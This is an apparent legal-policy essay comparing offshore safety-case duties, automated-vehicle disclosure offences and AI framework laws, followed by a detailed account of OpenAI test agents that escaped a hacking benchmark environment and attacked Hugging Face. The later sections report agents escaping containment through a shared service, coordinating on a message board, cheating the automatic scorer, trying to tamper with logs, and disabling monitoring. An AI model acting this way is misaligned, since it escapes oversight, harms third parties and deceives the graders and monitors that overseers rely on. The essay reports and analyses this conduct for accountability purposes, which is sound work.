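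The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, does not expect its inspectors to pursue every departure from a safety case. HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, which covers an earlier version of the duty, tells inspectors to act on significant matters and leave alone any oversight or detail that poses no serious risk. They must also check that they are using the latest version of the safety case. An intentionally inaccurate safety case is a serious contravention, because HSE accepts the document based on the information in it, without first verifying that information.

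Australia imposes a stricter duty. The Minister for Resources' *Explanatory Statement, Offshore Petroleum and Greenhouse Gas Storage (Safety) Regulations 2024* (2024) explains that nobody may carry out an activity contrary to the safety case in force, or to a condition the regulator attached when accepting it. Breach is a strict liability offence, so prosecutors need not prove intent, recklessness or negligence. The statement justifies this on the grounds that intent is extremely difficult to prove when the work is remote and several companies share the rights to a site, and that a breach can have severe consequences.

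The main exception is written consent from the regulator, the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA), which can consent only if the change would bring no significant new or increased risk. A defendant has to point to some evidence of consent, which is a lighter burden than proving a defence in Britain. Australian law also allows a defence of honest and reasonable mistake of fact.

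Several related provisions would help an investigator. Operators must keep the safety case, its revisions and its audit reports for at least five years. Workers must have access to the safety case whenever they are on the facility, whereas very few people at the Nimrod's home base knew that its safety case existed. It is also an offence to continue an activity after a significant new risk arises that the safety case does not address. In the hacking example, a rule like this could apply from April, when an engineer opened the route to the internet, even if nobody had promised another scan.

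### The prosecution of Technip

In 2015 the engineering company Technip was using a ship, the Wellservicer, to support divers on Chevron's Wheatstone gas project. The divers lived under pressure for weeks, and the plan called for a second vessel to help them in an emergency. When that vessel had to move elsewhere, Technip altered the plan through the change procedure in its safety case. After the vessel had left, discussions with the regulator, NOPSEMA, indicated that Technip had needed a formal revision of the safety case.

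Prosecutors charged Technip with carrying out work contrary to the safety case. A magistrate acquitted the company in April 2019 after finding that it had not been reckless, according to Business News. NOPSEMA's *Update on technip prosecution* (2020) records that the Supreme Court of Western Australia sent the case back for a rehearing. In August 2021, the Court of Appeal restored the acquittal. It found that Technip's representative had considered the risks to the divers and that the company had been concerned that the alternatives would also put workers at risk.

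There was therefore no fine, six years after the dive. The result might be different under the 2024 regulations, because prosecutors would no longer have to prove recklessness. Technip's belief that it could use its own change procedure might not help its defence if a court treated it as a mistake about the law. The Minister for Resources now says such procedures are suitable for temporary, short-term changes with equivalent or better safeguards, but do not replace formal revision when the risk increases significantly.

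The Technip charge was also unusual. CDPP's *Number of Offshore Petroleum and Greenhouse Gas Storage Act 2006 (Cth) charges* (2025), a table from Australia's federal prosecutors, lists 20 charges between January 2012 and September 2024, and only the Technip charge was for departing from a safety case. Courts found seven of the 20 charges proven and acquitted the defendants on seven, and prosecutors dropped the other six. The fines totalled A$1,805,000.

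Most of the fines, by value, came from charges under general safety duties. NOPSEMA's *Major offshore incidents* reports that a court in Victoria fined Stena Drilling A$330,000 in September 2015 for failing to implement and maintain safe systems of work. The magistrate accepted that Stena had systems, but said the charge arose from how it had implemented them on the day. NOPSEMA quotes her as saying that "scrupulous adherence to systems is essential". A company that ignores its own procedures can therefore be punished without being charged under the duty to conform.

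NOPSEMA's *DOF Subsea Australia Pty Ltd convictions* (2022) describes another diving case, in which seven divers complained to the regulator. The court convicted the company on three counts of negligently breaching its duties as an employer. The sentence appears to be three fines from May 2023, which total A$945,000.

Penalties may partly explain the prosecutors' choice. By 2015, a company that negligently breached the general duty faced a penalty of up to A$1,487,500. The maximum criminal fine for departing from a safety case is A$165,000, based on the penalty unit value of A$330 set in November 2024. The 2024 regulations add a civil penalty of up to A$1.65 million at the same rate. The minister justifies this amount as large enough not to look like a "cost of doing business".

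Four recent British cases also relied on other duties. HSE reports that an Aberdeen court fined Rowan Drilling £130,000 in December 2023, after a crane boom collapsed because the company had not checked the setting of a limit switch. Nobody was hurt. HSE's *Shell UK fined £560,000 following major hydrocarbon release* reports charges under separate regulations on fire and explosion. In HSE's *Oil and gas operator fined following incident on North Sea platform*, Ithaca Energy pleaded guilty to breaching rules on work equipment and was fined £300,000. HSE's *Offshore firm fined following death of worker on Valaris 121* describes a 2026 conviction under the 1974 Act.

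The duty to conform may still be useful despite the few prosecutions, because operators may comply with it or correct a problem when an inspector points it out. NOPSEMA can also withdraw its acceptance of a safety case for serious or repeated failures, and the facility must then stop operating. An operator may well fear a shutdown more than a fine of A$165,000. But there is little evidence from the courts that the duty to conform adds much to a general duty to operate safely.

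### False or withheld safety information

A company may mislead the regulator about what the evidence showed and then follow its safety case perfectly. Section 24 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* addresses this problem for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain. It covers companies responsible for how such a vehicle drives, licensed operators of journeys without a responsible human driver, and applicants for either role.

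A company commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading information that is relevant to safety, or fails to provide safety information that the law requires. Information is relevant if it would affect a reasonable observer's assessment of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone. The company can defend itself by proving that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. For a false claim, this is close to asking whether the company relied on it reasonably. Anyone who destroys, suppresses or alters required information in order to keep it from the government also commits an offence. Prosecutors must prove that intention, and the due-diligence defence is not available.

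Suppose a company reports that its vehicles fail to detect one pedestrian in 10,000 in heavy rain, although its tests showed one in 1,000. It may have committed the offence as soon as it submits the figure. If an outside laboratory sent it the wrong number, the company would have to show that it chose the laboratory carefully and checked the result properly.

Section 25 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a more serious offence if someone then dies or suffers serious injury. Prosecutors must prove that accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and that an incident of that kind caused the death or injury. In the example, the offence would cover a fatal collision with an undetected pedestrian in heavy rain, but not a death caused by brake failure on a dry road.

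Prosecutors would not have to prove that the regulator would have kept the vehicle off the road if it had seen the true figure. This makes their task easier than that of a negligence claimant, who must show what would have happened if the defendant had taken proper care. The company still has a defence if it can prove that its earlier offence no longer had a significant effect on the risk, for example because it had corrected the figure and fixed the detection software before the collision.

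Individuals can be liable too. The Act provides for companies to nominate a person responsible for particular safety information. If the company commits the basic offence, section 26 makes the nominated person guilty as well, unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions themselves. They cannot rely on the company's diligence. Section 27 covers senior managers who consent to or connive in the offence. The prison terms matter only for individuals such as these, because a company cannot be imprisoned.

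The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission recommended such offences in their 2022 joint report on automated vehicles, mainly because a regulator depends on developers for much of what it knows about a vehicle's safety, so the system works only if developers are candid. They wanted a more serious offence to apply when the missing information concerned the type of risk that later killed or injured someone. Regulators of frontier AI would depend on developers in the same way, since developers run many of the tests and choose what to report.

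The offences are untested. They were not in force when the Act received royal assent in May 2024, and the government plans to implement the full scheme in the second half of 2027. The Act also provides milder sanctions, including orders to correct a failure, fines without a criminal conviction, and orders to compensate road users for loss or inconvenience.

### Publishing a safety framework and following it

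California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Each must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

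This amounts to a duty to conform to a company policy rather than to a safety case. The attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer breaks its own framework, whether or not anyone suffers harm. The developer also must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. So if a developer honestly but wrongly reported that a model could not help with a cyberattack, a court would have to decide whether it had reasonable grounds for saying so.

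SB 53 also requires a report on each new frontier model, in which large developers summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. An investigator would learn from it what the developer had tested and concluded about that model. But the developer does not have to argue that the tests show the model is safe enough, as it would in a safety case.

The offshore rules also give a company less freedom to change its promises than California's rules give an AI developer. In Australia, the old safety case stays in force until NOPSEMA accepts the new one. In California, a developer can change its framework without approval, but must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. It could weaken a commitment it expected to break, release the model, and still comply with the framework in force on that day. Investigators could at least compare the versions and examine the reasons.

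The maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $500 million a year, and a smaller share for larger developers. If an independent monitor costs $2 million, a developer that cares only about money would rather pay one maximum penalty than install the monitor it had promised. But the total penalty could exceed the monitor's cost if a court counts each day or each test without the monitor as a separate violation.

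New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and largely follows California's model. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The legislature approved penalties of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations, but the governor negotiated them down before signing the bill.

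Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, which could reveal, before any incident, that a company had departed from its framework. Some caution is warranted because, in the Nimrod case, QinetiQ signed off work without reading the reports. An audit is useful evidence only if the auditor examined the records and was free to report unwelcome findings.

The EU comes closest to requiring a safety argument for a specific system. Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which could cause large-scale harm, and must report serious incidents. The accompanying Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it gives providers a recognised way to show that they meet these duties. Signatories prepare a company-wide framework and a report on each model. In the model report, they must justify why the risks are acceptable and identify reasonably foreseeable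 conditions in which that justification would no longer hold.

After an incident, the European Commission could compare what happened with those conditions. The Code's deadlines for a first incident report are two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for some other harms. Compensation is a separate matter and falls partly under the EU Product Liability Directive.

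The maximum fine depends on the provider's annual worldwide turnover, *T*:

maximum fine = max(0.03*T*, €15 million).

The two amounts are equal when turnover is €500 million. At €10 billion the maximum is €300 million, which is far more likely to influence a large company than $1 million. But the Commission fines breaches of the Act, not the Code. If a company failed to do what its model report describes, that would help prove a breach, but the Commission would still have to connect the failure to one of the Act's duties and show at least negligence.

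The enforcement record is short because these laws are new. The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began only in August 2026. The California complaint over the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, covered in the next section, contains allegations, not findings.

### Laws against deceptive statements

Older consumer-protection laws can also apply to what a developer publishes about safety. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits deceptive business practices. The FTC must show that a statement or omission would probably mislead reasonable consumers, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

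Companies also need a reasonable basis for an objective claim when they make it. If a developer advertises that its agent cannot leave a test environment, the FTC can ask what evidence the developer had at the time. A safety case with a sound argument and a recent scan might provide a reasonable basis even if the claim later proved false, but one with a scan from before the last network change might not.

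The FTC has used this law against AI companies that overstated how well their products worked. In 2024 it accused Evolv, which sells AI-assisted security scanners to schools, of making false claims about their ability to detect weapons. It alleged that a scanner had missed a knife that a student then used in a stabbing. Evolv settled by agreeing to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts. In 2025 the FTC alleged that Workado had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, when independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general-purpose text.

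Rules against deceiving customers apply less easily to claims about catastrophic risk. A school buys a scanner to find weapons, so a false claim about detection matters to its choice. It is less clear that a person who pays for a chatbot cares whether the developer repeated a test of its ability to help with biological weapons. Security claims would be more clearly material to a business that gives an agent access to its systems. A confidential safety case also cannot mislead consumers who never see it, though it may show that a public claim had no proper basis.

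The FTC's remedies for a first offence are limited. It can order a company to stop, and can generally seek civil penalties if the company breaks that order. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that one provision the agency had long used to recover money from companies did not allow this. The agency's other ways of recovering money are slower or apply to fewer cases.

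California's Unfair Competition Law could cost a developer more. It covers business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive members of the public, and a public prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone relied on it. A private claimant must have lost money or property. Because the law covers unlawful practices, courts can also treat breaches of many other laws as breaches of it. It is uncertain how far that applies to SB 53, whose own penalties only the attorney general can seek.

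Penalties of up to $2,500 per violation can add up to a large sum when a company commits many violations. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties under this law and a related one on false advertising. The company had marketed pelvic mesh implants misleadingly, and the penalty was $1,250 for each deceptive communication. If a court treated every copy of a misleading safety statement sent to a customer as a violation, 400 copies at $2,500 each could match the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

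### Whether enforceable promises become vague

Penalties for breaking a promise give a company a reason to promise less. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 hacking tests a year and staff forget the network scan before ten of them. If its framework requires a scan before every test, the developer could face up to $10 million in penalties under SB 53, assuming each missed scan counts as a separate violation. If the framework calls for scans "as appropriate", the attorney general might be unable to prove any violation, even though the tests are just as dangerous.

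Published frameworks were vague when Stelling and colleagues scored them in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so the law's penalties cannot explain most of that vagueness. Companies may have written vaguely because they anticipated regulation, worried about other lawsuits, or did not know which safeguards would work.

Companies also appear to have loosened their commitments before the law took effect. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It set conditions for doing so, including publicly acknowledging the change. The following month Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards to exclude some attacks by sophisticated insiders, shortly before releasing the first model it applied that standard to. Competition seems to have motivated OpenAI's change, while Anthropic's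 may reflect a more realistic view of what the safeguards could achieve, or reluctance to delay a release.

Anthropic's larger rewrite in February 2026 came a month after SB 53 took effect, so the law could have influenced it, but the timing alone can't show that it did. A better test would be to score the new frameworks against the criteria Stelling and colleagues used and see whether the wording became less specific where a broken promise now carries a penalty. Researchers would also need to compare the scores with those of companies the law doesn't cover, because competition and technical progress affect all companies.

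OpenAI's governance framework suggests that legislation can also make a safety document more specific. Its thresholds for deaths and damage are much like those in SB 53, but neither the statute nor OpenAI gives a maximum acceptable probability for such an event. Perhaps companies adopt a precise figure when the law supplies one and otherwise keep their discretion.

The offshore rules contain a stronger remedy, because a regulator must examine the document before the company can operate. If an operator wrote only that it would provide emergency support for divers "as appropriate", NOPSEMA could ask for details or refuse to accept the safety case. Prosecutors could bring a case against Technip because its plan was specific about the second vessel. However, HSE says that acceptance does not mean the installation is safe, and that an operator has to "show", not "prove", that its arrangements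 are adequate. HSE also tells operators to set realistic limits so that they do not need exemptions from their own safety cases.

A general duty to operate safely further reduces the benefit of vague drafting. Under the Australian regulations, acceptance of a safety case does not weaken the operator's other duties, so an operator whose safety case promises little can still face charges for unsafe work. SB 53 has no such duty and does not require approval of the framework, so it gives developers one of the clearest incentives, among the laws discussed here, to use vague wording such as "as appropriate".

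## The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face and the legal actions that followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has not published a safety case for that test and does not mention one in its account of the incident. Investigators and prosecutors have therefore had to work from the company's general statements about safety, its later account and a short review by outsiders. These sources establish most of what the agents did, but much less about who judged the test safe enough to run, or why.

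OpenAI published its account, the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the same day. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI.

### From the first warnings to the attack

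The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it without the filters that block dangerous hacking in its products, to measure the most the models could do. A research model that OpenAI used only internally and never meant to release carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, with fewer safeguards than the version customers use. The agents got out of the test environment by exploiting flaws in a shared internal service that supplied them with software.

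The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, agents start leaving one another notes on the shared service, which becomes a message board |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; at about this time an internal team notices message-board activity and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
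| 4–5 July | The service fails under the agents' activity; staff discover that agents have taken administrator control of it |
| 7 July | After repairs, OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, take control of some production systems and copy private code and data |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
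| 19–20 July | An alert about other activity leads OpenAI to discover its agents' role |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident |

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach affected its data. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had already been revoked. OpenAI made this request after an alert about an attack on its own infrastructure, and it might have taken much longer to find out if the agents had not attacked those systems.

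OpenAI concluded that hard tasks were a significant reason why agents began to probe their surroundings. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI's version contained 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. A safety case that assumed agents would work only on the problem they were given would have needed evidence about what they did when they could not solve it.

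### What the outside reviewers could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used the message board. Within four hours, the agents had a method of cheating that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI also reports the attempted tampering, but says none of the attempts it found changed the logs its graders and monitors saw.

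The review covered only part of the events. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at 7 to 13 July. The online version of the review by Wijk and colleagues gives a longer period, starting on 26 June. Neither period includes May, when the behaviour emerged, or the days when OpenAI worked out what had happened. The reviewers also set out to understand the agents' behaviour, not the decisions of OpenAI's staff. Outsiders have only OpenAI's account of most of the missed warnings, although the company had little reason to invent them.

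A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticised OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms, and called for investigators to have the access and editorial independence that the NTSB has after a plane crash. METR also says investigators should be able to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledges that such an investigation could take weeks or months.

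### OpenAI's statements and the findings

OpenAI's governance framework, published in May, is the clearest dated statement from before the attack. It covers models deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the risk comes from a model evading oversight. The announcement of the framework also mentions internal practices that go beyond legal requirements.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relies on other assurances. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that OpenAI told the public its testing had strict controls and constant oversight. He also notes that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

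The table compares these statements with the findings. It also includes the intended design of the test environment, which OpenAI described in August, and one claim that is only implied by what the company did.

| Statement | Date and source | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk process covers internal models "in some cases" | Governance framework, 28 May 2026 | An internal model was responsible for most of the attack | Not stated clearly enough to test |
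| Internal practices go beyond legal requirements | Announcement, 28 May 2026 | OpenAI has since added monitoring and isolation | Not stated clearly enough to test |
| AI makes new kinds of cyberattack possible | Warnings over nearly a decade, according to Bonta | Agents attacked a company without human direction | Supported |
| Testing has strict controls and constant oversight | Earlier assurances, according to Bonta | Staff missed warnings, and OpenAI's present reasoning monitor was not running | Contradicted, if OpenAI was referring to research tests |
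| Test agents are isolated from the internet | Intended design, described 26 August | Agents reached the internet in May and July | Contradicted |
| Test agents have no direct internet access | Technical report, 26 August | The agents in the attack used an indirect route | Supported |
| Controls identify suspicious activity | Intended design, described 26 August | Alerts on 27 June and 5 July, but the attack went unnoticed for days | Not stated clearly enough to test |
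| The repairs make it safe to resume | Implied by the restart on 7 July | Agents reached the internet on 8 July | Contradicted |

Only the first two rows come from dated documents that were public before the attack, and both are too vague to be proved false. The intended design is easier to test, but OpenAI described it after it had failed. An investigator would want the original design documents, to check whether engineers described the environment the same way at the time.

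The two rows about internet access show why the word "direct" matters. The agents never had a direct connection, so a safety case that claimed only this would still have been correct on that point after the incident. Its argument would have been bad because it inferred that the agents were isolated, even though they could use a shared service that had a direct connection. This service was part of the design from the start, unlike the download server in the earlier hacking example, which an engineer added after the scan.

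### The decision to resume testing

By 7 July, OpenAI's staff knew that agents had taken over the shared service. The staff had rebuilt it, removed the credentials that agents had been sharing and blocked the flaw they knew about. Whoever restarted the tests must at least have assumed that these repairs were sufficient. Agents reached the internet shortly after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

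The decision had some justification. The flaw that the agents used next was unknown, even to the company that made the software, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service had failed on 6 July. But the agents had already found one unknown flaw and exploited it for more than a week, so a careful engineer would have expected them to look for another. Closing the known flaw supported the claim that the agents could not repeat their earlier method, though it did little to support the broader claim that they could not get out.

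Knowledge of the danger was also divided among different groups at OpenAI. An internal team had seen message-board activity in May, and on-call staff had seen it in June. OpenAI says that its leaders for incident detection and response did not grasp the significance of the messages in early July. If one of them approved the restart without knowing about May, that person's reliance on the repairs may have been more reasonable than the company's conduct as a whole. OpenAI does not say in the technical report who approved the restart or what that person had read. A hazard log with an entry for the May activity would probably have recorded both facts, because someone would have had to close the entry or accept the risk.

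Better monitoring might have prevented the attack even after the isolation failed. The agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's systems a little over three days after they returned to the internet. OpenAI says that the monitor it now uses, which examines agents' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The agents' reasoning did contain warnings, including a passage quoted on LessWrong in which one agent described another's activity as malicious and decided not to take part. However, OpenAI improved its searches for this type of behaviour after it knew what to look for, so the monitor's success on July's records is weak evidence that it would catch a new type of misbehaviour.

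### California's complaint

Bonta sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The defendants are OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 others whom the state has not yet identified. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, one under the Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. No court has ruled on either.

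In the first claim, Bonta alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and that it allowed agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes a passage in which he contrasts OpenAI's promises with models that ignore instructions, cheat, try to deceive monitors and attack third parties.

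Much of that description matches OpenAI's own findings, but the part about deceiving monitors needs qualification. OpenAI found that agents had tried to mislead the automatic graders, but it found little evidence that they had tried to mislead human reviewers. To prove that the company itself deceived people, the state also needs the exact wording and date of each assurance. If OpenAI promised strict controls on its products, the failure of a research environment would not make that promise false. OpenAI stresses this difference between its products and its research environment. It reports that the attack did not affect customers' data, and that in preliminary experiments the instructions and software from its Codex coding product cut agents' tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99%.

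The public nuisance claim does not depend on what OpenAI told its customers. A public nuisance affects a community or a considerable number of people, and Bonta argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. OpenAI can reply that it needs to know how well a model can hack before it can design safeguards. That is a good reason to run such tests, but a weaker reason to run them in an environment that agents had already escaped. The court may therefore have to compare the tests as OpenAI ran them with the same tests under better isolation, taking into account the cost and delay of isolating them better. A safety case should already contain some of that comparison.

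What OpenAI knew is likely to matter too. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint makers liable because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing that it was dangerous. Bonta's office calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. In May, agents in separate training runs had used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials, which gave some warning about the target, though OpenAI says it has no evidence that this activity was connected with the July attack. The logs show what the company could have known in May, but they do not prove that anyone had read them at the time, so emails and witnesses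 would be needed to establish what it did know.

Other allegations will depend on evidence that the public has not seen. Bonta attributes the attack to a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Neither of the August reports examines deadlines, budgets or pressure from managers. Haddon-Cave could establish these for the Nimrod only through interviews and internal papers. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation and discouraging employees from raising concerns.

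The complaint includes no separate claim under SB 53. One possible reason is that OpenAI promises so little about internal models in its framework that a breach would be hard to prove. The incident also caused no known deaths and no reported damage near the law's $1 billion threshold, though the law concerns risks as well as actual losses. The state can avoid most of these arguments by using the older laws.

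### The 80 incidents and the remedies

According to IBTimes UK, Bonta says in the complaint that OpenAI admitted to his staff that agents had escaped its control in tests more than 80 times. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) calls the attack on Hugging Face "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". The two descriptions are not equivalent, because an agent that ignores an instruction and opens a forbidden web page may be out of control without attacking anyone. IBTimes UK cautions that the figure comes from OpenAI's own reports and does not represent 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

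Some of the other incidents sound serious. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that the complaint also describes access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. To interpret the total, a court would need to know each incident's date, severity and cause, and whether OpenAI had changed its safeguards after the previous one. Eighty similar failures would be much stronger evidence of carelessness than eighty different failures, each of which OpenAI had fixed.

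The number of test runs also matters because it determines the incident rate. If the 80 incidents came from 2 million runs, the rate would be one in 25,000, but if they came from 100 million, it would be one in 1.25 million. A low rate might help OpenAI show that its safeguards usually worked, but it would not reduce the harm to outsiders, who face the same 80 incidents however many runs there were.

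The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named companies, the penalties would come to

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The result would be very different if the court instead counted each misleading communication, as in the Johnson & Johnson case. A false assurance that reached 200,000 people could lead to penalties of up to $500 million against each company. The state would then recover far more for what OpenAI said than for what its agents did.

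Bonta also asks the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and restore money or property that it acquired through unfair competition. Profits from testing a model that OpenAI never sold may be difficult to identify. An injunction could have more effect. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the state wants to force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure test environments. If the order were specific enough, OpenAI would have a duty close to the offshore duty to conform.

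### OpenAI's reply and the use of its own reports

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, says the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He points to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for recognising when agents depart from instructions. NPR confirms that Anthropic and Meta also found that their systems had hacked into places they should not have, and TheWrap reports that Bonta was already examining Anthropic in September. But the problem being common is not in itself a defence, because if several companies knew that test agents could escape, each had more reason to expect it.

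Pusateri's better argument is that OpenAI investigated the incident and published embarrassing details. Those details, which include the May activity, the decision not to stop the run in June and the restart in July, now support much of the state's case. Courts generally allow one side to use the other side's own statements as evidence. The Associated Press reports that Bonta also cites two later disclosures. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

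These later reports are better evidence of the continuing risk than of what OpenAI knew in July. They may help the state obtain an injunction, because a judge has to consider whether the danger persists. They would be unfair evidence of earlier deception unless the state could show that OpenAI already knew or suspected what they describe when it gave its assurances.

The technical report also contains only what OpenAI selected from a much larger body of evidence. Bonta served an investigative subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times, or October, according to IBTimes UK. His office says OpenAI has still not answered detailed questions about the extent of the problem. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* covers a 22 November newsletter in which he was still repeating that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags" and reported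 no progress in the case.

### Other states and the Federal Trade Commission

In early August, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI in a letter to preserve all materials relating to the intrusion (MLex, 2026). They thought OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. The letter arrived before the technical report, which was useful because companies often delete logs on a schedule. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* states that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model. If that means a public release, OpenAI's account contradicts it. The difference matters to the legal claims because an internal test does not involve selling a product to anyone.

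Florida's action began before the attack. In a June complaint, the state's Attorney General accused OpenAI of deceptive practices and of creating a public nuisance with ChatGPT, and sought to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Florida has since asked for safety measures that would need approval from outside the company. Outside approval would address a weakness in the Hugging Face record, because the people who judged the repairs sufficient appear to have worked for the company that wanted to resume testing. On 30 September, an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission is also investigating OpenAI and other AI developers, and that investigation extends beyond the attack on Hugging Face.

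### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September, about a month after the technical report. Unlike a safety case for release, one for training has to argue that a run is safe enough to start and to continue, even if nobody outside the company will ever use the model. The Hugging Face incident is a strong argument for writing safety cases for training. Agents first used the message board during training, and OpenAI was never going to release the model behind most of the attack, so a safety case written for deployment might not have mentioned either. Feakins and colleagues criticised this gap in much of the AI literature.

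OpenAI also found that training had made the problem worse. In one run that contributed to the research model, agents probed infrastructure outside their task more often over time, because they sometimes earned rewards by doing so. A training safety case would therefore have to cover what the model is learning as well as how it is contained.

The remedies in OpenAI's August plan suggest some of the claims such a document would need. The table shows how investigators could use those claims.

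| Claim for a training run | The record in July | What an investigator could check |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk agents have no direct or indirect route to the internet | An intended design that relied on a shared service | Settings and escape tests for that run |
| A monitor covers every run in which the model can use tools | Reasoning monitors mainly covered internal coding, not research | The list of runs against the monitoring logs |
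| Staff receive alerts within 30 minutes, and pause the run if they cannot rule out a serious one in 30 more | On-call staff decided whether to stop | The times of the alert, the reply and the pause |
| Probing stays below a stated limit during training | Rates that OpenAI calculated after the attack | Rates measured during the run, and what staff did when they rose |
| Someone has resolved each earlier warning | Different teams knew about different events | The hazard log and the reasons for closing each entry |

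OpenAI describes several of these as goals, including complete monitoring and the 30-minute alert. Missing a goal would contradict the safety case only if the safety case relied on meeting it. The plan also lets some research agents use a cached internet service, even though agents misused that kind of access in May. A safety case would have to list such exceptions and explain why they were acceptable. After OpenAI's October disclosure, it would also need evidence that agents could not switch off the monitor.

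The August plan refers to two bodies that would be natural reviewers. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of safety leaders, assesses whether safeguards are adequate and makes recommendations to management. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's safety practices. The committee is independent of management, but the Foundation is a defendant in California. Neither body would provide the outside approval that Florida wants. QinetiQ approved the Nimrod safety case without reading it, so the record should also state what each reviewer examined before a run began or resumed.

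## Why fear of liability can make safety documents less honest

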